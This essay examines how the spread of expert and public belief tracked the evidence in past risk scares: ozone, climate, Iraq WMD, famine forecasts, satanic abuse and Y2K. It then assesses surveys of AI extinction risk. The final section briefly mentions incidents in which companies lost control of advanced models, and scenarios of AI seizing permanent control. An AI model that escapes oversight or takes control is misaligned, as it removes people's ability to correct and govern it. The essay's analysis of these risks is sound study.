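In March 1988, an international panel announced that ozone had also fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, with losses of up to 6% in winter. DuPont's chairman had just refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. According to NJIT, the company announced three weeks after that refusal that it would stop as substitutes became available.

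### What the spread of opinion showed about ozone

In late 1976, someone who followed this dispute but couldn't judge the chemistry would have seen the Academy support the hypothesis and DuPont resist it. DuPont had a business to protect and would probably have resisted whether or not the hypothesis was true, so its opposition was weak evidence. The Academy's support was much better evidence, and that person should have taken the danger seriously.

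By 1983, the same person would have seen both the official estimate and public interest collapse. Becoming less worried was reasonable, because the evidence had become more reassuring. But that evidence was misleading, because the models left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the polar stratosphere, which turned out to cause most of the damage over Antarctica. The person couldn't have known that, but could have noticed that the estimates had more than doubled and then fallen by at least three-quarters within seven years. An estimate that unstable could easily change again, so the latest figure of 2–4% was not a reason to dismiss the danger.

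Maxwell and Briscoe show that DuPont's interests had changed by the time it reversed its position, so the reversal is weaker evidence than a statement against its own interest would be. By the mid-1980s, ordinary CFCs were barely profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few competitors could make them. Customers would pay those prices only if governments restricted the cheaper chemicals.

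DuPont had begun to change its position in September 1986, before the decisive flights. It said publicly that it still saw no immediate hazard, citing measurements that showed no persistent change in the world's ozone over 20 years. But it now thought it prudent to limit CFC emissions, because nobody could say how much they could safely grow. Suppose there was a 60% chance that DuPont would say this if CFCs were a serious danger, and a 40% chance if they weren't but regulation seemed likely and substitutes were more profitable. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a reader's belief in the danger from 10% to 14%. If DuPont had had no substitutes to sell, the probabilities might have been 30% and 5%, and the resulting ratio of 6 would have raised the same reader's belief to 40%.

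DuPont's reversal in March 1988 was more informative in one respect. The company's commercial position barely changed that month, so the panel's report is the obvious explanation. But Maxwell and Briscoe note that managers expected the report to bring stricter regulation, and that one vice-president wanted DuPont to announce first and get the credit. A manager at the British producer ICI thought it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually be phased out.

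The best evidence was probably the judgment of Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist and the only industry member of the panel. He had seen the data, and his company had the most reason to find fault with them. As soon as the report came out, he and a colleague recommended cutting CFC production. People who could only follow the headlines would have seen DuPont's announcement but not this recommendation.

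### Global warming from 1896 to 1979

In 1896, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 5–6°C. He thought this would take 3,000 years of burning fossil fuels. In 1938, the British engineer Guy Callendar used records from about 200 weather stations to show that the world had been warming by about 0.005°C a year, and calculated that carbon dioxide could account for 0.003°C of this. Callendar was an amateur meteorologist, and most professionals were unconvinced. He also expected the warming to be beneficial, so even people who believed him had little reason to be alarmed.

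One obstacle was that nobody could measure carbon dioxide accurately enough to know whether it was building up. Charles David Keeling solved this by measuring it in remote places, including Antarctica and, from 1958, the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa. By 1965, his data showed a clear rise, much faster than Arrhenius had assumed. That year, a panel of President Johnson's science advisers warned that the climate could change measurably by 2000. In 1967, the climate modellers Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 2°C.

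Temperature records seemed to contradict global warming. In 1963, the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell showed that the world had been cooling since the 1940s. Some scientists blamed aerosols, tiny particles from industry and farming that reflect sunlight. After severe winters in 1972 and 1973, the press began to write about a coming ice age. Many people still believe that climate scientists in the 1970s expected global cooling.

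In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) searched journals for papers from 1965 to 1979 about climate change over the following decades or century. They classified 7 papers as pointing to cooling, 44 as pointing to warming and 20 as neutral. The cooling papers received only 12% of the citations. Splitting the list at the end of 1974 shows that opinion was shifting.

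| Period | Cooling | Neutral | Warming | Share pointing to warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1974 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 46% |
| 1975–1979 | 2 | 10 | 31 | 72% |

These figures partly reflect what scientists chose to study. Peterson and colleagues counted a paper that estimated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide as a warming paper, and a paper on the cooling effect of aerosols as a cooling paper, even if it made no forecast. But the figures are consistent with a 1977 survey in which 24 leading climatologists, on the whole, expected slight warming.

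A person who relied on the press in 1975 could easily have misjudged what scientists expected of the climate. That year, *Newsweek* published the much-cited article "The Cooling World", and the *New York Times* ran one article on possible cooling and another on a warming trend. The *Newsweek* article named four scientists but quoted none of them predicting that the cooling would continue. Three described the recent cooling, which was real, and the fourth discussed farming. A reader would have learned more by asking what each scientist expected than by counting articles.

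The most informative changes of mind came from two scientists whose own work had suggested cooling, because they knew the best case for it and had some reason to defend it. In 1971, Stephen Schneider and a colleague calculated that a fourfold increase in aerosols could trigger an ice age. Critics found mistakes, and by 1975 Schneider's later work had shown that the paper overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. Mitchell, who had discovered the cooling trend, suggested in 1968 that the effect of aerosols might eventually outweigh that of carbon dioxide, but Peterson and colleagues class three of his papers from the 1970s as pointing to warming.

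By 1979, the separate lines of evidence were coming together. A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5–4.5°C of warming, and its report did not mention an ice age. The foreword warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Even someone who knew only that the panel had reached this conclusion should have taken warming seriously, although most of the public had still heard little about it.

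### From the Charney report to general acceptance

In 1988, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was confident that greenhouse gases would warm the world but said that natural variation might still explain the warming so far. In 1995, it found that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. It then judged the probability that people had caused most of the recent warming to be at least 66% in 2001, 90% in 2007 and 95% in 2013. In 2021, it called the human influence on warming unequivocal.

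Anyone who gives a claim a 66% probability should expect later evidence to confirm it more often than not, so this steady rise does not show that the earlier reports were too cautious. A reader who adopted the panel's figure in 2001 should have kept raising it as the evidence came in, but should not have treated each report as the work of a new group of experts, because the reports drew on much of the same research.

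Agreement in published papers rose to a similar level. In 2004, Oreskes examined 928 abstracts on global climate change and found none that rejected the view that people were causing recent warming. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues classified almost 12,000 abstracts and found that 97% of those that took a position agreed that people were causing global warming. About two-thirds took no position, which is normal once scientists have stopped arguing about a question.

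Such a count is evidence only for the claim it tests. A scientist can be sure that people are warming the planet but unsure how much damage this will do. Vickers similarly leaves "anthropogenic climate change" off a list of established facts but includes the narrower claim that the air held more carbon dioxide in 2020 than at any time in three million years.

Agreement about the cause of warming meets Miller's conditions fairly well. Scientists in many countries, with different training and funding, have studied it using satellites, ocean measurements, ice cores and basic physics, and some of these methods could have contradicted the others. In 1938, Callendar's case depended on a few calculations and weather records of uneven quality, so although he was largely right, an onlooker had much less reason to think so than one does now.

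### How much a lack of consensus shows

Arrhenius published his calculation about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus, and 94 years before the first IPCC report, as the AI blog Planned Obsolescence points out. The post compares science to a court, where strict rules exclude some good evidence, such as rumours about a defendant, to make verdicts more trustworthy. Scientists likewise require evidence strong enough to convince people with very different priors. A person who has to decide sooner can reasonably give some credence to a danger that scientists have not yet accepted.

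The 80 years make scientists seem slower than they were. Arrhenius expected the warming to take thousands of years, so someone who accepted his calculation in 1896 would have had no reason to expect a problem soon. Good evidence of rapid change came only with Keeling's measurements. The Charney report came 14 years after the 1965 warning, the same length of time as between Molina and Rowland's paper and DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs.

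A lack of consensus about a danger should reassure people mainly when scientists have had a fair chance to detect it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real before learning that experts have not accepted it. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Stage of research | Chance of no consensus if the danger is real | Chance of no consensus if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
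|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can yet make the key measurements | 97% | 99% | 0.98 | 9.8% |
| Early measurements exist but are hard to interpret | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 8.0% |
| Scientists have had good measurements for decades | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 2.4% |

Global warming in 1938 was close to the top row, and ozone in 1983 was probably in the middle one. The lack of a consensus should not have reassured anyone much in either case. Experts' actual beliefs could still matter. The Academy's estimate of 2–4% was a better reason to worry less about ozone than the lack of agreement among scientists.

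Learning that experts have not accepted a danger may reassure a reader only slightly, but it should never make the reader more worried, because the ratios in the table are all below 1. Arrhenius and Callendar deserved more attention because of their calculations, not because others ignored them.

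## Past risk beliefs whose spread outran the evidence

Concern about ozone and global warming grew as scientists took more measurements. Governments, professions or much of the public accepted other warnings on far thinner evidence, though these warnings often came with similar official statements, expert agreement and constant news coverage.

### Iraq's mobile laboratories

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They also said it had mobile laboratories for making them, and most of the agencies thought it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Other countries' intelligence services also believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. After the US-led invasion in March 2003, search teams found no biological stockpiles, mobile laboratories or revived nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association,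 the presidential Silberman-Robb commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments.

The claim about the laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed on what he said, but refused to let the Americans question him. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was truthful. Three other informants supplied one report each. One was a known fabricator whose report nobody had withdrawn, and another later retracted his story. US agencies still attributed the claim to multiple sources.

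Suppose an informant like Curveball had a 60% chance of telling this story if the laboratories existed and a 20% chance if they didn't, since a good story might help him settle abroad. His account has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a reader's probability from 30% to 56%. The ratio is still 3 after his hundredth report. A reader who treated the four informants as independent, and each as informative as Curveball, would use a ratio of 3⁴, or 81, and end at 97%.

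Some people at the CIA had doubts. An American official who met Curveball in May 2000 thought he was badly hungover, and noticed he spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In autumn 2002, a representative of the intelligence service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that he might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources. At a heated meeting that December, an operations officer argued that nobody had vetted Curveball. The lead analyst on the subject replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source, and the analyst prevailed.

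On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about the laboratories to the United Nations Security Council. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* reproduces the passage, in which Powell said other sources had corroborated an eyewitness's account and listed three of them. The National Security Archive traces the claim mainly to Curveball. Powell had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but the commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told him about the doubts.

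The analysts also explained away evidence against their view. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories took, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive anyone watching by satellite. In a memorandum, the CIA treated years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were "well hidden". But if each search had a 30% chance of finding laboratories that existed, five independent failures would multiply the odds that they existed by 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

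The initial suspicion was reasonable. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought, and in 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons. The commission objected that this suspicion became a presumption. It found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments, but the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported that CIA analysts who argued after the war that the agency should admit its mistake were forced out of their jobs.

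The public couldn't have known that the four sources were mostly one, but it could have known that UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, made hundreds of visits and found no stockpiles.

### Famine forecasts after *The Population Bomb*

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by announcing that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that, whatever anyone did, hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and the world's death rate would rise substantially.

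The book sold about two million copies and made Ehrlich a regular guest on American television. The geographer Desrochers describes the book as the latest in a long line of similar works. One of them, William and Paul Paddock's *Famine 1975!* (1967), proposed that the United States stop sending food to countries it considered beyond saving, an idea Ehrlich praised.

These authors mostly relied on the same argument, that population was growing faster than the food supply could, so their agreement was little evidence about whether farmers could grow food faster. Even a close fit to past data can mislead. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a 1960 paper that extended the historical curve of population growth to a date when population would become infinite. The paper's formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, not far above the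 actual 6.1 billion, but about 27 billion for 2020, when the actual figure was 7.8 billion.

The famine forecast failed sooner. According to an encyclopedia article on Ehrlich's book, also called *The Population Bomb*, the world's annual death rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90. If 200 million more people had starved over the 1970s, in a world of about four billion, the rate would have risen by about 5 per 1,000. Famines in those decades, including in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, killed millions of people, far fewer than forecast. Calories per person have risen by 24% while the population has more than doubled, according to the same article.

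Higher yields explain most of this. Farmers worldwide harvested about 1.4 tonnes of cereals per hectare in the early 1960s and about twice that by 1990. Ehrlich thought India could not feed its growing population. The country's best wheat harvest before 1968 was about 12 million tonnes, but with new wheat varieties and better rains, it harvested more than 16 million in 1968 and about 20 million in 1970.

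A reader of Ehrlich's book could therefore have looked up that year's Indian harvest and found reason to doubt the forecast that no programme could help. One good harvest wouldn't have been conclusive, and India had just relied on American grain through two severe droughts. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, warned in 1970 that it had provided only temporary relief unless population growth slowed.

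Paul and Anne Ehrlich looked back on the book in 2009 and, according to Desrochers, mostly stood by it. They admitted underestimating the new crops, but argued that the book had drawn attention to a real problem and had, if anything, been too optimistic about the environment. Ehrlich also suggested that 200–300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the forecast was right, because chronic hunger was already killing people before 1968 and Ehrlich had predicted that death rates would rise.

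Being wrong did little harm to Ehrlich's standing. After he died in March 2026, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, 2026) listed the many prestigious awards his work had won. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a tribute in a leading scientific journal for calling him a visionary without mentioning his support for coercive sterilisation in India. An expert's later prestige is poor evidence that an old warning was sound, since people may be honouring other work.

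### The satanic abuse scare

In the 1980s, many American therapists, social workers and police officers came to believe that secret networks of satanists were abusing children and murdering people in rituals. An early source was *Michelle Remembers* (1980), by the Canadian psychiatrist Lawrence Pazder and a patient, which described a satanic cult she had recalled in therapy. In 1983, a mother accused a teacher at the McMartin preschool, near Los Angeles, of molesting her son. Interviewers questioned several hundred children and concluded that most had been abused, and some of the children described animal killings and secret tunnels. The case ended in 1990 with no convictions.

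Training seminars carried the claim from one profession to another. Therapists described what their patients had recalled, and police officers who specialised in occult crime handed out lists of warning signs. Audience members then asked their own patients and witnesses about these signs, and speakers at later seminars could present any answers that matched as new evidence. Television brought the idea to the general public, most famously in Geraldo Rivera's two-hour special on devil worship in October 1988.

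Leading questions could have produced the matching stories. In 1998, Sena Garven and colleagues tested techniques from the McMartin interviews on children aged three to six, asking about a man who had read a story to their class. When interviewers only asked suggestive questions, the children wrongly agreed with 17% of the false accusations. When interviewers also praised the answers they wanted and said other children had already given those answers, the children agreed with 58%. Two interviewers who had never met could therefore get the same false story by using the same method, like the people in Barnett's example who all judged a chicken's sex by its strut.

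Kenneth Lanning, the FBI's specialist in crimes against children, tended to believe the first accounts of ritual child abuse he heard, in 1983. But the allegations grew until they involved thousands of offenders and tens of thousands of murders, and investigators still had little or no physical evidence. Believers were impressed that victims who had never met told similar stories. In his 1992 guide for investigators, Lanning said this similarity was the main reason he had begun to doubt the allegations, and he looked for other explanations, including rumours, television and overeager interviewers. He didn't doubt that child abuse was common, or that some abusers might use rituals to frighten children.

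Because the alleged conspiracy was so large, the lack of physical evidence counted much more heavily against it. If each secret murder has a 5% chance of leaving something that police can find, the chance of finding nothing is 95% after one murder but only 0.6% after a hundred. Each new allegation without physical evidence should therefore have made the conspiracy as a whole less credible, but speakers at the seminars treated it as support.

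Two studies published in 1994 supported Lanning. In the United States, Gail Goodman and colleagues surveyed therapists and agencies that had together heard more than 12,000 allegations of ritual abuse, and found no clear corroboration of an organised satanic cult. A few therapists had reported a very large share of the cases. For the British government, the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine examined 84 cases of alleged ritual abuse. She found evidence of rituals in three, none of them satanic.

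People who doubted the stories risked condemnation here too, because they seemed to be abandoning abused children. Some believers claimed that Lanning was a satanist who had infiltrated the FBI.

### The millennium bug

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s, people feared that this would disable banks, power grids and aircraft. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300–600 billion worldwide on repairs and replacements, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

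The Y2K fault was real. Programmers who set clocks forward in tests saw systems fail, and some faults escaped repair. Thousands of British card terminals stopped working in the last days of 1999. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. People still dispute how much damage there would have been without the huge repair effort.

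The quiet New Year hardly helps to settle whether the danger was serious. If it was serious but programmers fixed it, there might have been a 90% chance of a quiet night. If it was always small, the chance might have been 98%. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.92, which would barely change anyone's estimate.

Countries and firms that did little to prepare provide a better test. The economist John Quiggin and other critics pointed to countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which had started late or spent much less than the United States and Britain, and to the many small firms that waited to see what broke. None of them had a disaster. If the chance of avoiding disaster was 30% when the danger was serious and 95% when it was small, the likelihood ratio is 0.32, and a reader who started with a 50% belief that the danger was serious would fall to 24%.

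Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on computers. The countries could also buy software that American companies had already fixed, and learn from early repairers which systems didn't need attention. If these advantages raise the 30% to 60%, the ratio is 0.63 and the reader's probability falls only to 39%. On balance, the evidence suggests a good part of the spending was unnecessary, but not that the programmers were wrong to look for problems. Banks and insurers, whose records are full of dates, probably did need most of their repairs.

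### The cases side by side

| Belief | Separate origins | Direct measurement | Forecasts tested | Opponents converted against interest | Cost of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Several: chemistry, ground stations, aircraft | Yes, decisive by 1987 | Yes; the Antarctic loss was worse than forecast | Partly; DuPont had substitutes to sell | Low |
| Global warming | Many: physics, thermometers, ice cores | Yes | Yes, broadly confirmed | Yes, scientists whose own work had suggested cooling | Low in the 1970s |
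| Iraq's mobile laboratories | Mostly one informant | Inspectors found nothing | Failed searches did not count | None prominent | High inside the CIA |
| Mass famine | Many books, one main argument | Harvests were rising | Yes, and they failed | None prominent | Low |
| Satanic abuse | Many accounts, shared seminars and methods | Police found almost nothing | Rarely; searches failed | The reverse: Lanning stopped believing | High |
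| Millennium bug | Many separate tests of computers | Yes for the fault, no for its total effect | Only where people made few repairs | Unclear; firms paid for repairs, but consultants profited | Fairly low |

Direct measurements were probably the most useful thing to check at the time. A person who knew no chemistry, agronomy or police work could still ask whether anyone had looked for the harm itself and what they had found. The answer was usually public, though it could mislead, as the reassuring ozone measurements of the 1970s did.

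It was harder to tell whether a belief had separate origins. Anyone who read two of the famine books could tell that they made the same argument, and people at a seminar on satanic crime could have asked where the speaker had learned about it, but Curveball's role was secret. An outsider who can't find out how many sources an official claim has should allow for the possibility that it has only one.

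The other features were only partly visible. Ehrlich's forecast had a deadline, so people could check it by about 1980 but not in 1968. Few opponents changed sides in any of these cases, so a lack of converts is weak evidence. The penalties for dissent are clearest to those who suffer them, though an outsider can notice when believers treat doubt as a moral failing.

A warning can do well on most of these tests and still be false. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza virus, and one of them died. Respected scientists identified the virus, which was similar to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918–19. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) describes why experts expected an epidemic. No new strain had ever appeared without causing one, and some thought major epidemics came every eleven years, as in 1946,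 1957 and 1968. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine, which caused some deaths.

The error came from relying on a pattern drawn from very few past epidemics, and consulting more experts who relied on the same pattern could not have corrected it. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea.

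### Attempts to count past alarms

These cases are hand-picked and famous for how they turned out, so they give no base rate. Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to choose features that separate the good warnings from the bad ones.

The sociologist Allan Mazur worked from a list that someone else had made, Edward Lawless's 1977 account of public controversies over technology. Mazur took 31 health warnings from it, dating from 1948 to 1971, and checked which had held up. Resources' review of Mazur's book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

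About 58% of these alarms were true. But Lawless chose warnings that had become public controversies, which leaves out any that people ignored. The warnings also concerned dangers such as pesticides and drugs, whose effects scientists could test on animals or look for in hospital records. The figure is therefore a poor prior for a danger that nobody can study in these ways.

Mazur's comparisons between alarms may be more useful than the total. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. For example, if 40% of the officials' and campaigners' warnings were true, more than 80% of the scientists' were, and the odds differed by a factor of at least six. There are important exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, who wrote as a journalist and a citizen when she warned about pesticides in *Silent Spring*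 (1962). Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own rather than amid other health scares. Heavily promoted warnings were as likely to be true as the rest, which suggests a likelihood ratio of about 1 for media coverage alone. With only 31 cases, however, Mazur could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment. Only four met their definition of a false alarm: the swine flu programme, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American corn. They judged that the risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases and that the evidence was still unsettled in another third.

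The figure of 4 in 88 is not the share of all alarms that are false, because the list contains alleged false alarms and so leaves out nearly all the warnings that everyone accepts as true. The definition is also narrow, since regulators must have acted and scientists must later have become highly confident that the suspected danger did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was wrong and frightened many parents, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to count but objects that the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The study does show that critics' lists of false alarms need checking too.

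Neither count includes warnings of human extinction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts AI at the end of a series of feared catastrophes that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich. These comparisons combine very different claims. The absence of nuclear war doesn't show that the people who feared it were wrong about the danger. Many fears about new technology were also much smaller than a fear of human extinction. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel caused madness, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which did kill people.

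AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* discusses five examples of scientists raising that possibility about their own work, and calls the situation unusual. Physicists could check some of these fears by calculation. Those on the American atomic bomb project worked out that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and those at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, examined and rejected the fear that its new collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Five examples are too few for a base rate, and a danger that physicists can rule out with known equations is not much like one that depends on how future machines and governments behave.

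Even a longer list could not include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to compile it. Every extinction warning on the list would have failed to come true, whether the risks were negligible or people were lucky.

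## How opinion on AI risk has changed, and among whom

No list of past alarms can give a base rate for human extinction, so readers have to rely more on what informed people think about AI in particular. Polls from 1972 show that some computer scientists were worried about AI long before September 2026, but it is much harder to tell whether computer scientists have become more worried since then.

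### Machine learning researchers

In 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Some answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of these thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming.

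Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "existential catastrophe". Catastrophe got 18% on average, but that figure depended on the mix of respondents. Two-thirds of the 170 responses came from people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on human-level AI. The first group gave catastrophe an average of 18%, and the second gave it 24%. The most-cited authors in AI gave it 8%, and members of the Greek association for AI gave it 6%.

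AI Impacts avoided this problem by sending its surveys to everyone it could reach who had published at certain leading machine learning venues. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The researchers' median probability for an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey was the largest of the three, with 2,778 respondents out of about 20,000 people invited.

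In 2023, respondents also answered one of three versions of a more direct question, chosen at random.

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

The probability in the middle row is higher than the one above it, but it shouldn't be, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. The difference between 5% and 10% in any of these surveys therefore deserves little weight.

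AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and its FAQ lists the results as coming soon. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) still takes its researcher medians of 5–10% from the earlier surveys. The latest published figure in the series therefore seems to be from autumn 2023, three years before Jacob Coxon's resignation, which is too early to show whether researchers' own estimates rose as alarm spread to the public.

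### Other groups and other questions

In June and July 2024, 4,260 people who had published AI papers answered a survey by a team at University College London (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team did not ask for a probability of extinction. Only about 3% of replies to the open-ended question named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

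O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. It is good evidence against the idea that AI researchers worry mostly about extinction, but it doesn't contradict the median of 5%. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and is nearly certain that AI-generated misinformation will spread could easily name misinformation. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% of replies concerned alignment and control, 2% advanced AI, 2% unspecified safety fears and 1% disempowerment. Together with the 3%, these make up only 12% of replies, or less if some replies fell into more than one category.

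People who work on preventing such disasters are at the other extreme. At the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, 59 attendees gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so the lowest answer matched the typical machine learning researcher's. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent attributed most of the danger to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. People who think extinction unlikely rarely get invited to such an event, and one commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

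Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a more precisely defined catastrophe, in which AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by then.

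| By the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures could overstate or understate the risk of the kind of catastrophe in H, the serious-risk hypothesis. Under the panel's definition, a disaster that kills a billion people counts even if humanity recovers completely, but a future in which AI systems take permanent control without killing anyone does not.

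National security specialists have also given estimates. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reports that 40% of respondents to its survey saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. The survey closed before a series of security incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models, and its lead author thinks those incidents would have affected the answers.

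In the newest survey of researchers, reported in November 2026, more than half of those questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). In the University College London survey two years earlier, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). This may mean that researchers have become more cautious. But the two results don't measure the same opinion, because a person can oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" and still be happy with its present speed. Someone might also want a slowdown to protect jobs or prevent cyberattacks, without thinking about extinction.

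To measure a change of opinion, we need to ask the same kind of people the same question at different times. For extinction risk, only AI Impacts has done this on a large scale. Charting these results by date would not show anyone changing their mind, although the risk would start at 18% in 2013, fall to 5%, stay there until 2023, fall to 3% in 2024, rise to 25% in February 2026 and fall to between 2% and 10% by June.

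### Criticism of the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked people to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. He argued that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took the survey but regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

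Part of Dietterich's objection can be checked against the table above, where the direct questions about extinction don't assume that such machines will exist and the medians are no lower. Van Erven's point is harder to answer, since people who imagine different mechanisms are in effect estimating different things. Grace acknowledges a related weakness, that it isn't clear what outcomes the respondents had in mind. Some wrote about bad outcomes other than extinction, so the 5% may include only a small chance of everyone dying.

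O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that the survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (September 2026), Shendruk similarly objects that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Grace agrees that such forecasts are unreliable. But she replies that governments have to bet on some guess about the future whenever they decide how strictly to regulate a technology, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

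Only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part. This is normal for a survey of its size, since an analysis that Grace cites gives an expected rate of about 10% for invitation lists of over 20,000 people. Grace puts the response rate for the University College London survey at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%. The higher figure matches the number of people who began the survey, and the final dataset includes a little over half of them.

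A low response rate does no harm if those who reply think like those who don't. The concern is that worried researchers were keener to take part. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered how much this could matter. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If such people were three times as likely as others to respond, the true share among all the researchers invited would be:

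(0.4 / 3) / (0.4 / 3 + 0.6) ≈ 18%

That would be a big correction, but it would still leave nearly one AI researcher in five with an estimate that high.

Grace gives several reasons to think the real bias is much smaller. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents could earn $50, which should attract people who don't care about extinction. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Half of the respondents were asked about everyday dangers, such as misinformation, before they were asked about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

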